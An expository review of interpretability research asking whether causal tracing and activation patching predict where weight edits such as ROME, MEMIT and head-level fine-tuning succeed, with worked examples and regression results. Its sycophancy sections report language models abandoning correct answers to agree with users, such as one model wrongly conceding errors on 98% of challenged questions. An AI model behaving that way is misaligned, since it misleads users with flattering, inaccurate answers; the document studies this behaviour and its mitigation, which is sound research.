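# Whether causal localization predicts where weight edits succeed: factual editing and sycophancy heads

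## Locating a behaviour, editing weights, and the assumption that joins them

Causal localization is the search for the internal parts of a neural network that cause a behaviour. Researchers change what a part produces while the network runs and measure how much the network's output changes. In large language models, they have used this method to look for the parts that store a fact and those that make a model agree with a user who is wrong. Model editing makes a lasting change to a model's behaviour by changing its weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

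It seems natural to find the parts of a model that carry a behaviour before retraining those parts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on factual edits and found almost no statistical relation between localization scores and how well an edit worked. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reasoning to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, by locating a small set of components and training only those. Whether localization and editing success are also nearly unrelated for sycophancy depends on what each experiment measures.

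### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the update at layer l is

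z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and normalizing them gives the probability of each possible next token.

An attention layer consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a head's basic function as moving information from one token position to another. They showed that each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer, so an experimenter can swap one head's contribution without changing theirs. An MLP layer processes each position separately, and researchers often credit MLP layers with storing facts.

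### Activation patching and ablation

An activation is the vector that a component produces on a particular run. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Take two prompts, "The Prado is in the city of" and "The Uffizi is in the city of", with invented numbers:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Prado prompt and gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.90. The experimenter saves the activations.
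2. In the second run, the model processes the Uffizi prompt and gives "Madrid" 0.02.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Uffizi prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one MLP layer, at the last token of the museum's name, with the saved Prado version. "Madrid" now gets 0.46.

The patch restored (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.50 of the clean output. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full probability. Repeating the patched run for every layer, head or position gives a map of scores. Hase and colleagues used this fraction with causal tracing, a variant in which the second run uses the original prompt with random noise added to the subject words.

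The example copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether the original activation was necessary, by putting an Uffizi activation into the Prado run and checking whether "Madrid" becomes less likely. The two methods can identify different components. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the output. If either A or B is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

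How much this matters in practice varies widely. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all attention heads by each method. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ by a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On a task of picking the right name to finish a sentence, where the prompts differed more, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They also proved that single-component scores need not predict the effect of patching several components at once. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads reduced performance on the name task less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. Scores for individual heads may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of training the top few dozen together.

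Ablation, or knockout, replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, so it needs no second prompt. The experimenter then checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching with a second prompt instead, partly because a pair of prompts isolates one difference and partly because ablation tends to push the model further from its usual internal states. However, a pair of prompts about the Prado and the Uffizi finds the components that respond differently to the two museums and misses those that make the answer a city at all.

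The choice of measure can also change the localization result. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that varying the metric and method could change interpretability results. A localization score therefore depends on the prompts, the direction of patching and the measure, and a poor match with editing results might come from any of these.

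### Direct and total effect

Ablating a head removes its contribution to the residual stream and changes what every later component that depends on it computes. The head's total effect includes both changes. To measure its direct effect, the experimenter changes the head's output but holds all other components at their values from the normal run, so the change reaches the model's output only through the residual stream. Path patching can do this because it restricts a patch to chosen paths through the network.

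A layer's direct and total effects can differ widely. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, removing it has a direct effect of −2.0, later layers restore about 1.4, and the total effect is only −0.6. Ablation would rank such a layer much lower than path patching would. Early layers showed the reverse pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect.

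Older papers use terms that are easy to misread here. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early study of attention heads and gender bias, uses "indirect effect" to mean the part of a prompt's influence that passes through a given head. This includes everything the head goes on to cause, so it corresponds to the head's total effect in the sense above.

### Weight edits

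Patching and ablation last for only one forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters, so it can affect every later prompt.

Suppose a component multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to get an output h = Wx. Patching replaces h at one position in one run, whatever x is. An edit replaces W with W + ΔW, so the output becomes Wx + ΔWx for every input. To change the answer on one prompt, an editor has to find a ΔW that produces the new answer there and keeps ΔWx close to zero for inputs whose outputs should stay the same. Researchers therefore measure edit success, the extent to which the edit produces the intended behaviour, separately from side effects.

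Some methods calculate ΔW for a single fact. ROME, the main method Hase and colleagues tested, rewrites one MLP matrix this way. Fine-tuning finds ΔW through further training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make examples of the wanted behaviour more probable. Researchers can confine this training to chosen layers or heads by freezing the other weights, which means leaving them unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W₀ + BA. On GPT-3, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The product can be merged into W₀ after training, so the change is as permanent as any other weight edit.

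### Two tests of sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer, or adopts a false one, to agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the term more broadly, for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which includes giving a poem more positive feedback when the user claims to like it. Two of the paper's tests concern factual answers.

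In the stated-answer test, the user suggests a wrong answer with the question: "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. In the "Are you sure?" test, the user objects to the model's answer without offering an alternative: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models date from 2023, but the behaviour persists in newer work. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that stating a wrong belief led all three models tested to give matching wrong answers.

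Results from tests that use a bare challenge need to be checked before they are applied to tests in which the user also names an answer, and vice versa. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, added a named answer to a bare challenge from an existing benchmark and changed nothing else. The share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points across three small open models. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because a model that abandons its answer under a bare challenge has no named alternative to switch to. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that studies of stated answers usually combine the user's disagreement with the answer the user supplies. In its own tests, bare challenges led models to abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones.

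Patching on stated-answer prompts might pick out heads that carry the user's suggestion into the reply, but an "Are you sure?" prompt contains no suggestion to carry. Patching on hard items may also find heads that have more to do with uncertainty than with deference. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which used 103,939 graded replies from eight models, found that most concessions on hard items came from models that could not reliably solve them. It therefore makes sense to localize on questions that the model gets right when nobody objects.

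### Three meanings of "predicts"

The assumption under test is that causal localization predicts where weight edits succeed. It often enters by the back door. Having located a behaviour, researchers edit the component in question, see the behaviour change, and take this as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues accept this as a reasonable check, but list three further claims that it leaves open:

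- **Proportion:** the higher the localization score, the better the edit works.
- **Necessity:** the edit has to be at the located site, because edits elsewhere fail.
- **Best site:** edits may work elsewhere too, but none works as well as one at the located site.

Another invented example shows how these come apart. Patching gives layers 5, 12 and 20 scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An edit at layer 5 then achieves a success of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything from 0.80 up counts as working. The other two layers could have turned out in any of these ways:

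| Case | Edit at layer 5 | Edit at layer 12 | Edit at layer 20 | Same order as the scores? | Layer 5 necessary? | Layer 5 best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | no | no | no |

A researcher who edits only layer 5 sees 0.90 in every row, and would have to edit the other layers too to tell whether the scores were a good guide (A) or pointed to the worst of the three layers (D).

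Researchers can also test proportion at a single layer by making hundreds of different factual edits there and checking whether edits work better for facts with higher scores at that layer. Many of these edits are still made away from the located site, because the scores for those facts peak elsewhere.

There are usually too many possible sets of attention heads to try them all. Chen and colleagues rank heads by path patching and train only the highest-ranked, a method they call pinpoint tuning. The ranking helps only if those heads respond to training better than others would. A random-component control tests this by giving the same training to the same number of randomly chosen heads. If the random heads do as well, the ranking contributed nothing to edit success, however strongly the located heads affected the output under patching. One random draw may be lucky or unlucky, so a convincing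 control needs several.

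## Comparing tracing scores with edit success, fact by fact

Researchers have tested the proportion claim most directly on factual edits. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME.

### From average traces to the middle layers

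Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. Causal tracing follows the three runs of the Prado example, but the second run keeps the original prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise removes most of the information about the subject but leaves the rest of the prompt intact. The researchers then restore one clean activation and measure its effect as the resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle".

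The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual stream vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP or attention output of one layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored each type of output across ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

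In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream but held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers still did, as one would expect if the MLP layers in between recall the fact. The team concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject when they process the last token of its name. They therefore edited layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, the centre of the MLP effect. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, they used averaged traces to choose layer 6 as ROME's default.

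These are averages over many facts, and individual traces could look quite different. For instance, when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

### The rank-one edit

An MLP layer works in two steps. A first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the layer's input into an intermediate vector, k, and a second matrix, W, turns k into the output, Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it goes through three steps:

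1. It collects the key for the subject, k\*, by running several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the intermediate vector at the last subject token.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
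3. It replaces W with a matrix that returns v\* for k\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key x, the output moves by

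(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is always the same vector, which is why the update has rank one. The second is a number that equals 1 when x is k\* and stays close to 0 for keys that have little in common with k\*. For a given layer, ROME thus exactly solves the problem of changing one answer while disturbing others as little as possible. The formula does not help in choosing the layer, which Meng and colleagues chose using tracing.

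*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. In GPT-J, average traces pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT spreads each change over all six. It first works out what the residual stream should contain at layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. Starting at layer 3, it then closes one sixth of the gap between the current and target values, one fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, and so on until it closes the rest at layer 8.

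### Scoring each fact at each layer

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing across layers after averaging both over facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two also matched for individual facts. They wrote a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of" and Seattle. With v(t,l) for the clean activation at token t and layer l, the tracing effect is

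p(o_true | s_noise, r, v(t,l)) − p(o_true | s_noise, r)

In words, this is the probability of the true answer with the activation restored, minus its probability without. Since a model that was unsure of a fact to begin with has less probability to regain, they divided this by the total loss:

p(o_true | s, r) − p(o_true | s_noise, r)

In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, noise cut the probability that GPT-J gave "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and scored the middle layer by the largest fraction of the lost probability recovered at any token. This gave every fact one tracing score per layer.

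They measured edits on the same scale from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the new answer before the edit, and p′ is its probability after the edit.

- **Rewrite score:** (p′ − p) / (1 − p) on the prompt that the edit targets. It is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved.
- **Paraphrase score:** the same fraction on rewordings of the prompt, averaged.
- **Neighbourhood score:** 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|) on prompts about similar subjects, for which the old answer is still correct. A score of 1 means that the edit left them alone.

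One of Hase and colleagues' edits changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If the edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.97, the rewrite score is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. If the probability that Ripollès, a neighbouring subject, is in Sweden also rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.90. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on the rewrite score because it is closest to what ROME optimizes.

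### What they found in GPT-J

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues that pairs 21,919 factual prompts with false new answers. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of it and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. They then used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last.

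At layer 6, the correlation between tracing scores and edit success was −0.13, whereas the proportion claim predicts a clearly positive one. The correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but tracing scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in edit success at that layer (r² = 0.017). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Traces for many of the edited facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, so these facts did not seem to be located at layer 6. Part of this spread depends on how many neighbouring layers the experimenter restores. A ten-layer window favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4 because a window centred near the edge of the network covers fewer layers. Narrower windows move peaks towards both ends. Still, ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%, so it must have overwritten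 many facts whose traces peaked at other layers.

Hase and colleagues also combined the edits at all layers into one analysis of more than 5,000 fact-layer pairs. They compared three regressions for predicting the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in the score that a regression accounts for.

| Information used | What the regression predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Edit layer | the average score of all edits at that layer, whatever the fact | 0.947 |
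| Tracing effect | a score on one straight line, whatever the layer | 0.016 |
| Both | a score on a separate straight line for each layer | 0.948 |

The first row gives the R² for predicting an edit's score from its layer alone, using the average score at that layer. The last row adds how strongly the fact traced to that layer. This should improve the prediction if localization is informative about editing, but it raised R² by only 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of variance explained.

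### Making the edit more like the trace

A possible explanation is that tracing and editing were set up to do different things. Tracing restores a true answer to a noisy prompt, whereas ROME writes a false answer to a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing problems, some of them much closer to tracing:

- **Error Injection** makes a false answer more probable, as above.
- **Tracing Reversal** makes the model give, on the clean prompt, the answer it gave when the subject was noised.
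- **Fact Erasure** makes the true answer less probable.
- **Fact Amplification** makes the true answer more probable still.
- **Fact Forcing** makes the true answer more probable on a prompt with a noised subject, which is also what tracing does.

They solved each with four editors: ROME at one layer, MEMIT across five, and constrained fine-tuning at one layer or at five. Constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training with a limit on how much each weight can change. The five-layer editors could change exactly the layers that tracing had restored. The table shows how many more percentage points of the variance in rewrite score the regression explained when the tracing effect was added to the edit layer.

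| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Many of these gains are statistically significant, including the 0.1 points for ROME under Error Injection, but with thousands of edits even a very small effect can be significant. The edit layer alone explained roughly 60% of the variance on average. Matching the number of edited layers to the tracing window did not help much either.

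For ROME and MEMIT, tracing scores added almost nothing to predictions of how well erasure would work. This result is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the usual view that facts are stored in particular places. One would expect a fact to be easier to remove where it is stored, even if writing a new fact might work anywhere.

Fact Forcing is the exception, at least with fine-tuning. The other editing problems had already varied the target answer and whether the edit raised or lowered its probability, without much effect, so Hase and colleagues attribute the exception to the noised subject. The figure of 3.2 points also somewhat understates the relation. With five-layer fine-tuning, the edit layer explained 63.4% of the variance, and tracing accounted for about 9% of the remaining 36.6%, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 among facts edited at the same layer would produce. So tracing can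 predict something about editing when the edit uses the same kind of noised input, but Hase and colleagues acknowledge that editing a model's answers to such inputs has little practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, they found it better to ignore a fact's trace and edit an early-to-middle layer every time.

### Other data, models and localization methods

The result held across many variations of the experiment. On ZSRE, a dataset of natural questions rather than sentences to complete, the edit layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 4.2%. In GPT2-XL, Hase and colleagues edited at 14 layers and ran only Error Injection and Fact Forcing. Tracing again added the most in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, about 2 points.

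They also replaced tracing with representation zeroing, a form of ablation. They started from the clean prompt, set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much the true answer's probability fell. Correlations with edit success were again near zero across layers. This second test was useful because restoring and removing an activation can identify different components, so a mismatch that appeared only with tracing might have come from the tracing method.

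Another possibility was that the facts were too spread out across layers. If information about a fact builds up over most of the network, any layer holds some of it, and an edit could work anywhere without contradicting localization. Hase and colleagues therefore selected the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers reached half of the peak effect. For ROME, the R² for predicting edit success was 0.927 with the edit layer, 0.020 with tracing, and 0.929 with both. The sample is small, about 11% of the facts, but these are the facts for which tracing should have best predicted where edits succeed.

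The regressions barely changed when Hase and colleagues used wider tracing windows or Meng and colleagues' original unscaled measures. The unscaled measures gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6. Hase and colleagues also computed tracing scores only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, and found no positive correlation at any layer.

### The ceiling objection

The main ROME result has a problem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for a tracing score, or any other property of a fact, to predict.

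The layer-only regression had a root mean squared error of 0.073 and an R² of 0.947, which together imply a total variance of about 0.073² / 0.053, or 0.10. If edits at eight of the nine layers averaged 0.98 and edits at layer 28 nearly all scored 0, that difference alone would produce a variance of about 0.095, almost the whole total. The high R² therefore probably reflects mostly that ROME fails at the last layer and works at the others, rather than a fine-grained ranking of layers.

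The correlation of −0.13 has the same weakness, since it comes from the layer where the average score was 99%. The methods could easily have scored higher, but Hase and colleagues tuned them at that layer to keep rewrite scores from going above 99%, which left only a little room for variation.

The objection is weaker against their other results. With one-layer fine-tuning under Error Injection, the edit layer explained 75.6% of the variance. The remaining quarter or so was variation between facts edited at the same layer, and tracing explained 0.2 percentage points of it. On ZSRE, the layer-only regression had a typical error of 0.158, more than twice its error on CounterFact, and tracing still predicted little.

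Paraphrase scores provide a better test, because an edit can succeed on the exact prompt and fail on a rewording. For ROME under Error Injection, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and tracing scores explained another 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain for any combination of problem and editor was 2.7 points, for ROME under Fact Amplification.

R² also doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so these small gains need not favour localization. Hase and colleagues plotted ROME's overall score, the mean of the three measures, against the tracing effect and found a somewhat negative slope at most layers, meaning that facts with a stronger tracing effect at the edited layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit well.

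These results do not completely remove the ceiling problem, because the researchers tuned fine-tuning to the same 99% limit at layer 6, and average R² values do not show how many individual edits were close to perfect. But the paraphrase and fine-tuning results make it unlikely that ROME's high scores masked a strong relation between tracing scores and edit success. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, a 2026 paper on selecting layers for editing, cites Hase and colleagues for a weak correlation across several editing problems. That claim has better support than one based only on the 0.947 and 0.016 figures.

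The ceiling makes the proportion claim hard to test with ROME, but it also counts directly against the necessity claim. If each fact had to be changed at the layer where its trace peaks, edits could hardly succeed more than 96% of the time at layers 1, 13 and 25.

### Many layers could store a fact

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. Information about a subject builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, and an edit at one layer may override what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute. A trace would then show where the model stores a fact now, but other layers might also be able to store a new one.

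*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this idea. The researchers used ROME at layer 17 of GPT2-XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" was the model's leading candidate by layer 24. Before it, nothing related to South Africa entered the top ten until layer 39. The trace for this prompt pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results.

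The idea is closer to the original ROME paper than the two groups' disagreement suggests. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect a fact's own trace to identify the best of those layers. The two groups differ on how much the order of layers matters, though both cite the same 2021 study of BERT by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues. Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if only nearby layers are interchangeable. But Hase and colleagues found high rewrite scores well outside the middle layers, and they admit that their own hypothesis does not explain how later layers can use information that arrives at an unusual point.

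If edits work at many sites, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the researchers found where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch reach a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, based on a case in which optimized edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model.

Hase and colleagues used two datasets of short English prompts about simple relations, and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. They warn that results may differ for larger models, other kinds of knowledge, and other localization or editing methods. The caveat about methods matters most for sycophancy, because Hase and colleagues located and edited whole MLP layers and did not score or train any attention heads.

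### One fact or all facts

An editor can use localization scores to choose a layer in two ways. One is to trace each fact and edit it at the layer where its own trace peaks. Hase and colleagues mostly test this approach in their regressions. The other, which ROME and MEMIT use, is to average the traces of many facts and edit all of them at the layer with the highest average.

An invented example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose tracing scores average 0.40 at layer 6 and 0.15 at layer 24, and that editing any fact scores 0.95 at layer 6 and 0.70 at layer 24, whether the fact's own tracing score there is 0.10 or 0.80. The average tracing score correctly identifies layer 6 as the better layer. But the edit layer explains all of the variance in edit success, and each fact's own tracing score adds nothing, which is the pattern Hase and colleagues reported. Choosing the layer with the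 higher average tracing score would give the best possible results, while choosing by each fact's own score would move some edits to layer 24, where they do worse.

This happens because the regression gives every layer its own average. The edit-layer term therefore absorbs any success tracing has in predicting which layers are better to edit, and tracing gets credit only for predicting differences between facts within a layer. Regressing on tracing alone does not solve the problem, because it mixes differences between layers with differences between facts. For ROME, the differences between layers also come largely from one failure at layer 28.

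A single fact's trace may be a poor measurement. In GPT2-XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. The trace for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These few examples come from a software demonstration and cannot show how common such shifts are. Random error like this pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variance in tracing scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.28. Noise could therefore easily hide a weak relation, but it would have to be very heavy to hide a strong one. Averaging over 1,000 facts removes most of the noise, so average traces could be a good guide even if individual traces are not.

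Some evidence on averages favours tracing. When Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best at layer 18, close to the centre of the traced range. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last subject token. They also advise always editing an early-to-middle layer, which agrees with the average traces behind ROME's default of layer 6. However, ROME's rewrite scores alone would have justified almost any other layer.

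The fine-tuning results in the ROME paper's appendix are less favourable to tracing. To compare ROME fairly with fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues used 50 CounterFact records to search for the best layer at which to fine-tune MLP weights. Counting layers from 0, they chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J for ordinary fine-tuning, and layer 0 in both models for the constrained version. None of these is near the layers that tracing identified. They chose partly by how well edits left neighbouring facts unchanged, so the best layer depends on the measure as well as the editor. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that later layers were generally better for avoiding changes to a subject's other properties, the reverse of the pattern on most of their other scores.

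Editing methods still rely on averages. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models to select the layers for MEMIT, and finds that instruction tuning moves the peak in one Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. Choosing layers separately for each input has not shown a clear advantage. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), it raised success on the requested edit from 95.2% to 96.0% compared with using layers from causal tracing, but lowered generality from 93.3% to 91.1%. How well average traces match average edit success seems to vary by model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

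Choosing attention heads for sycophancy resembles the second use. Chen and colleagues train one set of heads to change the model's behaviour on all prompts, including ones it has never seen. Hase and colleagues found near-zero correlations when testing whether a score can distinguish one fact from another at a fixed layer. Pinpoint tuning instead depends on whether the average score can distinguish heads that respond well to training from those that do not.

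The fact-by-fact results therefore mean we cannot presume that path patching will choose the right heads, though they do not show that it will choose the wrong ones. Strong causal effects did not reliably coincide with successful edits, even when Hase and colleagues designed the edit to imitate the trace. The fine-tuning searches by Meng and colleagues are a closer precedent, since pinpoint tuning is also a form of fine-tuning. Average tracing pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but the best layers to train were the first two.

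## Editing at every layer in other models and with other methods

Average tracing scores are a good guide to choosing a layer if edits also work best, on average, at the highest-scoring layers. Researchers can check this with a sweep, making the same edits at one layer after another and comparing the results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* combines such a sweep with three localization methods. Other sweeps measure only the edits, but some of them use fine-tuning, as pinpoint tuning does.

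### A different kind of language model

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right and predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model is instead trained on texts in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask symbol, and it predicts all the masked tokens at once from the visible tokens on both sides. To answer a prompt, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt and predicts a token for each one. It fills in the most probable prediction, then predicts the others again, and repeats this until no masks are left.

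Where a model looks up facts could depend on whether it is autoregressive or a masked diffusion model. In an autoregressive model, the last token of "Space Needle" is the first position with access to the whole name, which may be why tracing finds such a strong effect there. In a masked diffusion model, every position has access to the whole prompt, so the lookup could in principle happen elsewhere.

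The researchers concentrated on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and ran further experiments on three others. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch, while Dream has 7 billion and was trained starting from the weights of the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same depth, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B.

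Tracing followed the method of Meng and colleagues, except that the researchers added eight masks to each prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. All four models had the familiar peak at the last subject token, in the MLP outputs of early to middle layers, but it was weaker in the diffusion models. When the models were similarly confident in the right answer, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. The researchers infer that diffusion models spread the recall of a fact over more layers and positions.

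### Three localization methods and one sweep

To test whether the result depended on tracing, the researchers also located facts in LLaDA and Dream with gradient attribution and MLP knockout. Gradient attribution multiplies an MLP output m by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to m, giving m · ∇ log p(o). This estimates, without changing the run, how much the answer depends on that output. MLP knockout sets the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten neighbouring layers and measures how far the log-probability falls.

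The editing sweep used MEMIT to write 500 new facts from CounterFact into a window of four neighbouring layers, and moved the window up through the network one layer at a time. Each window's score was its efficacy, the share of facts for which the model then generated the new answer.

To compare the localization methods, the researchers combined the gradient scores over the same ten-layer windows that tracing and knockout used. To compare localization with editing, they combined the localization scores over each four-layer editing window. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the windows in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

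| Rank correlation with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In LLaDA, tracing and editing ranked the windows in almost the same order. In Dream, tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

The best editing window in Dream was layers 4 to 7. The researchers report that the best range overlapped with the traced one in both LLaDA and Dream, though not exactly, so the correlation of 0.33 does not mean that tracing pointed to a bad place in Dream. The correlation is low largely because edits also worked at layers with low tracing scores. When many windows do about equally well, small differences decide their order, which lowers a rank correlation further. The Dream result is therefore good evidence that edits can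 succeed away from the traced site and that success does not rise in proportion to the tracing score, but it is weaker evidence against using the trace to choose a layer.

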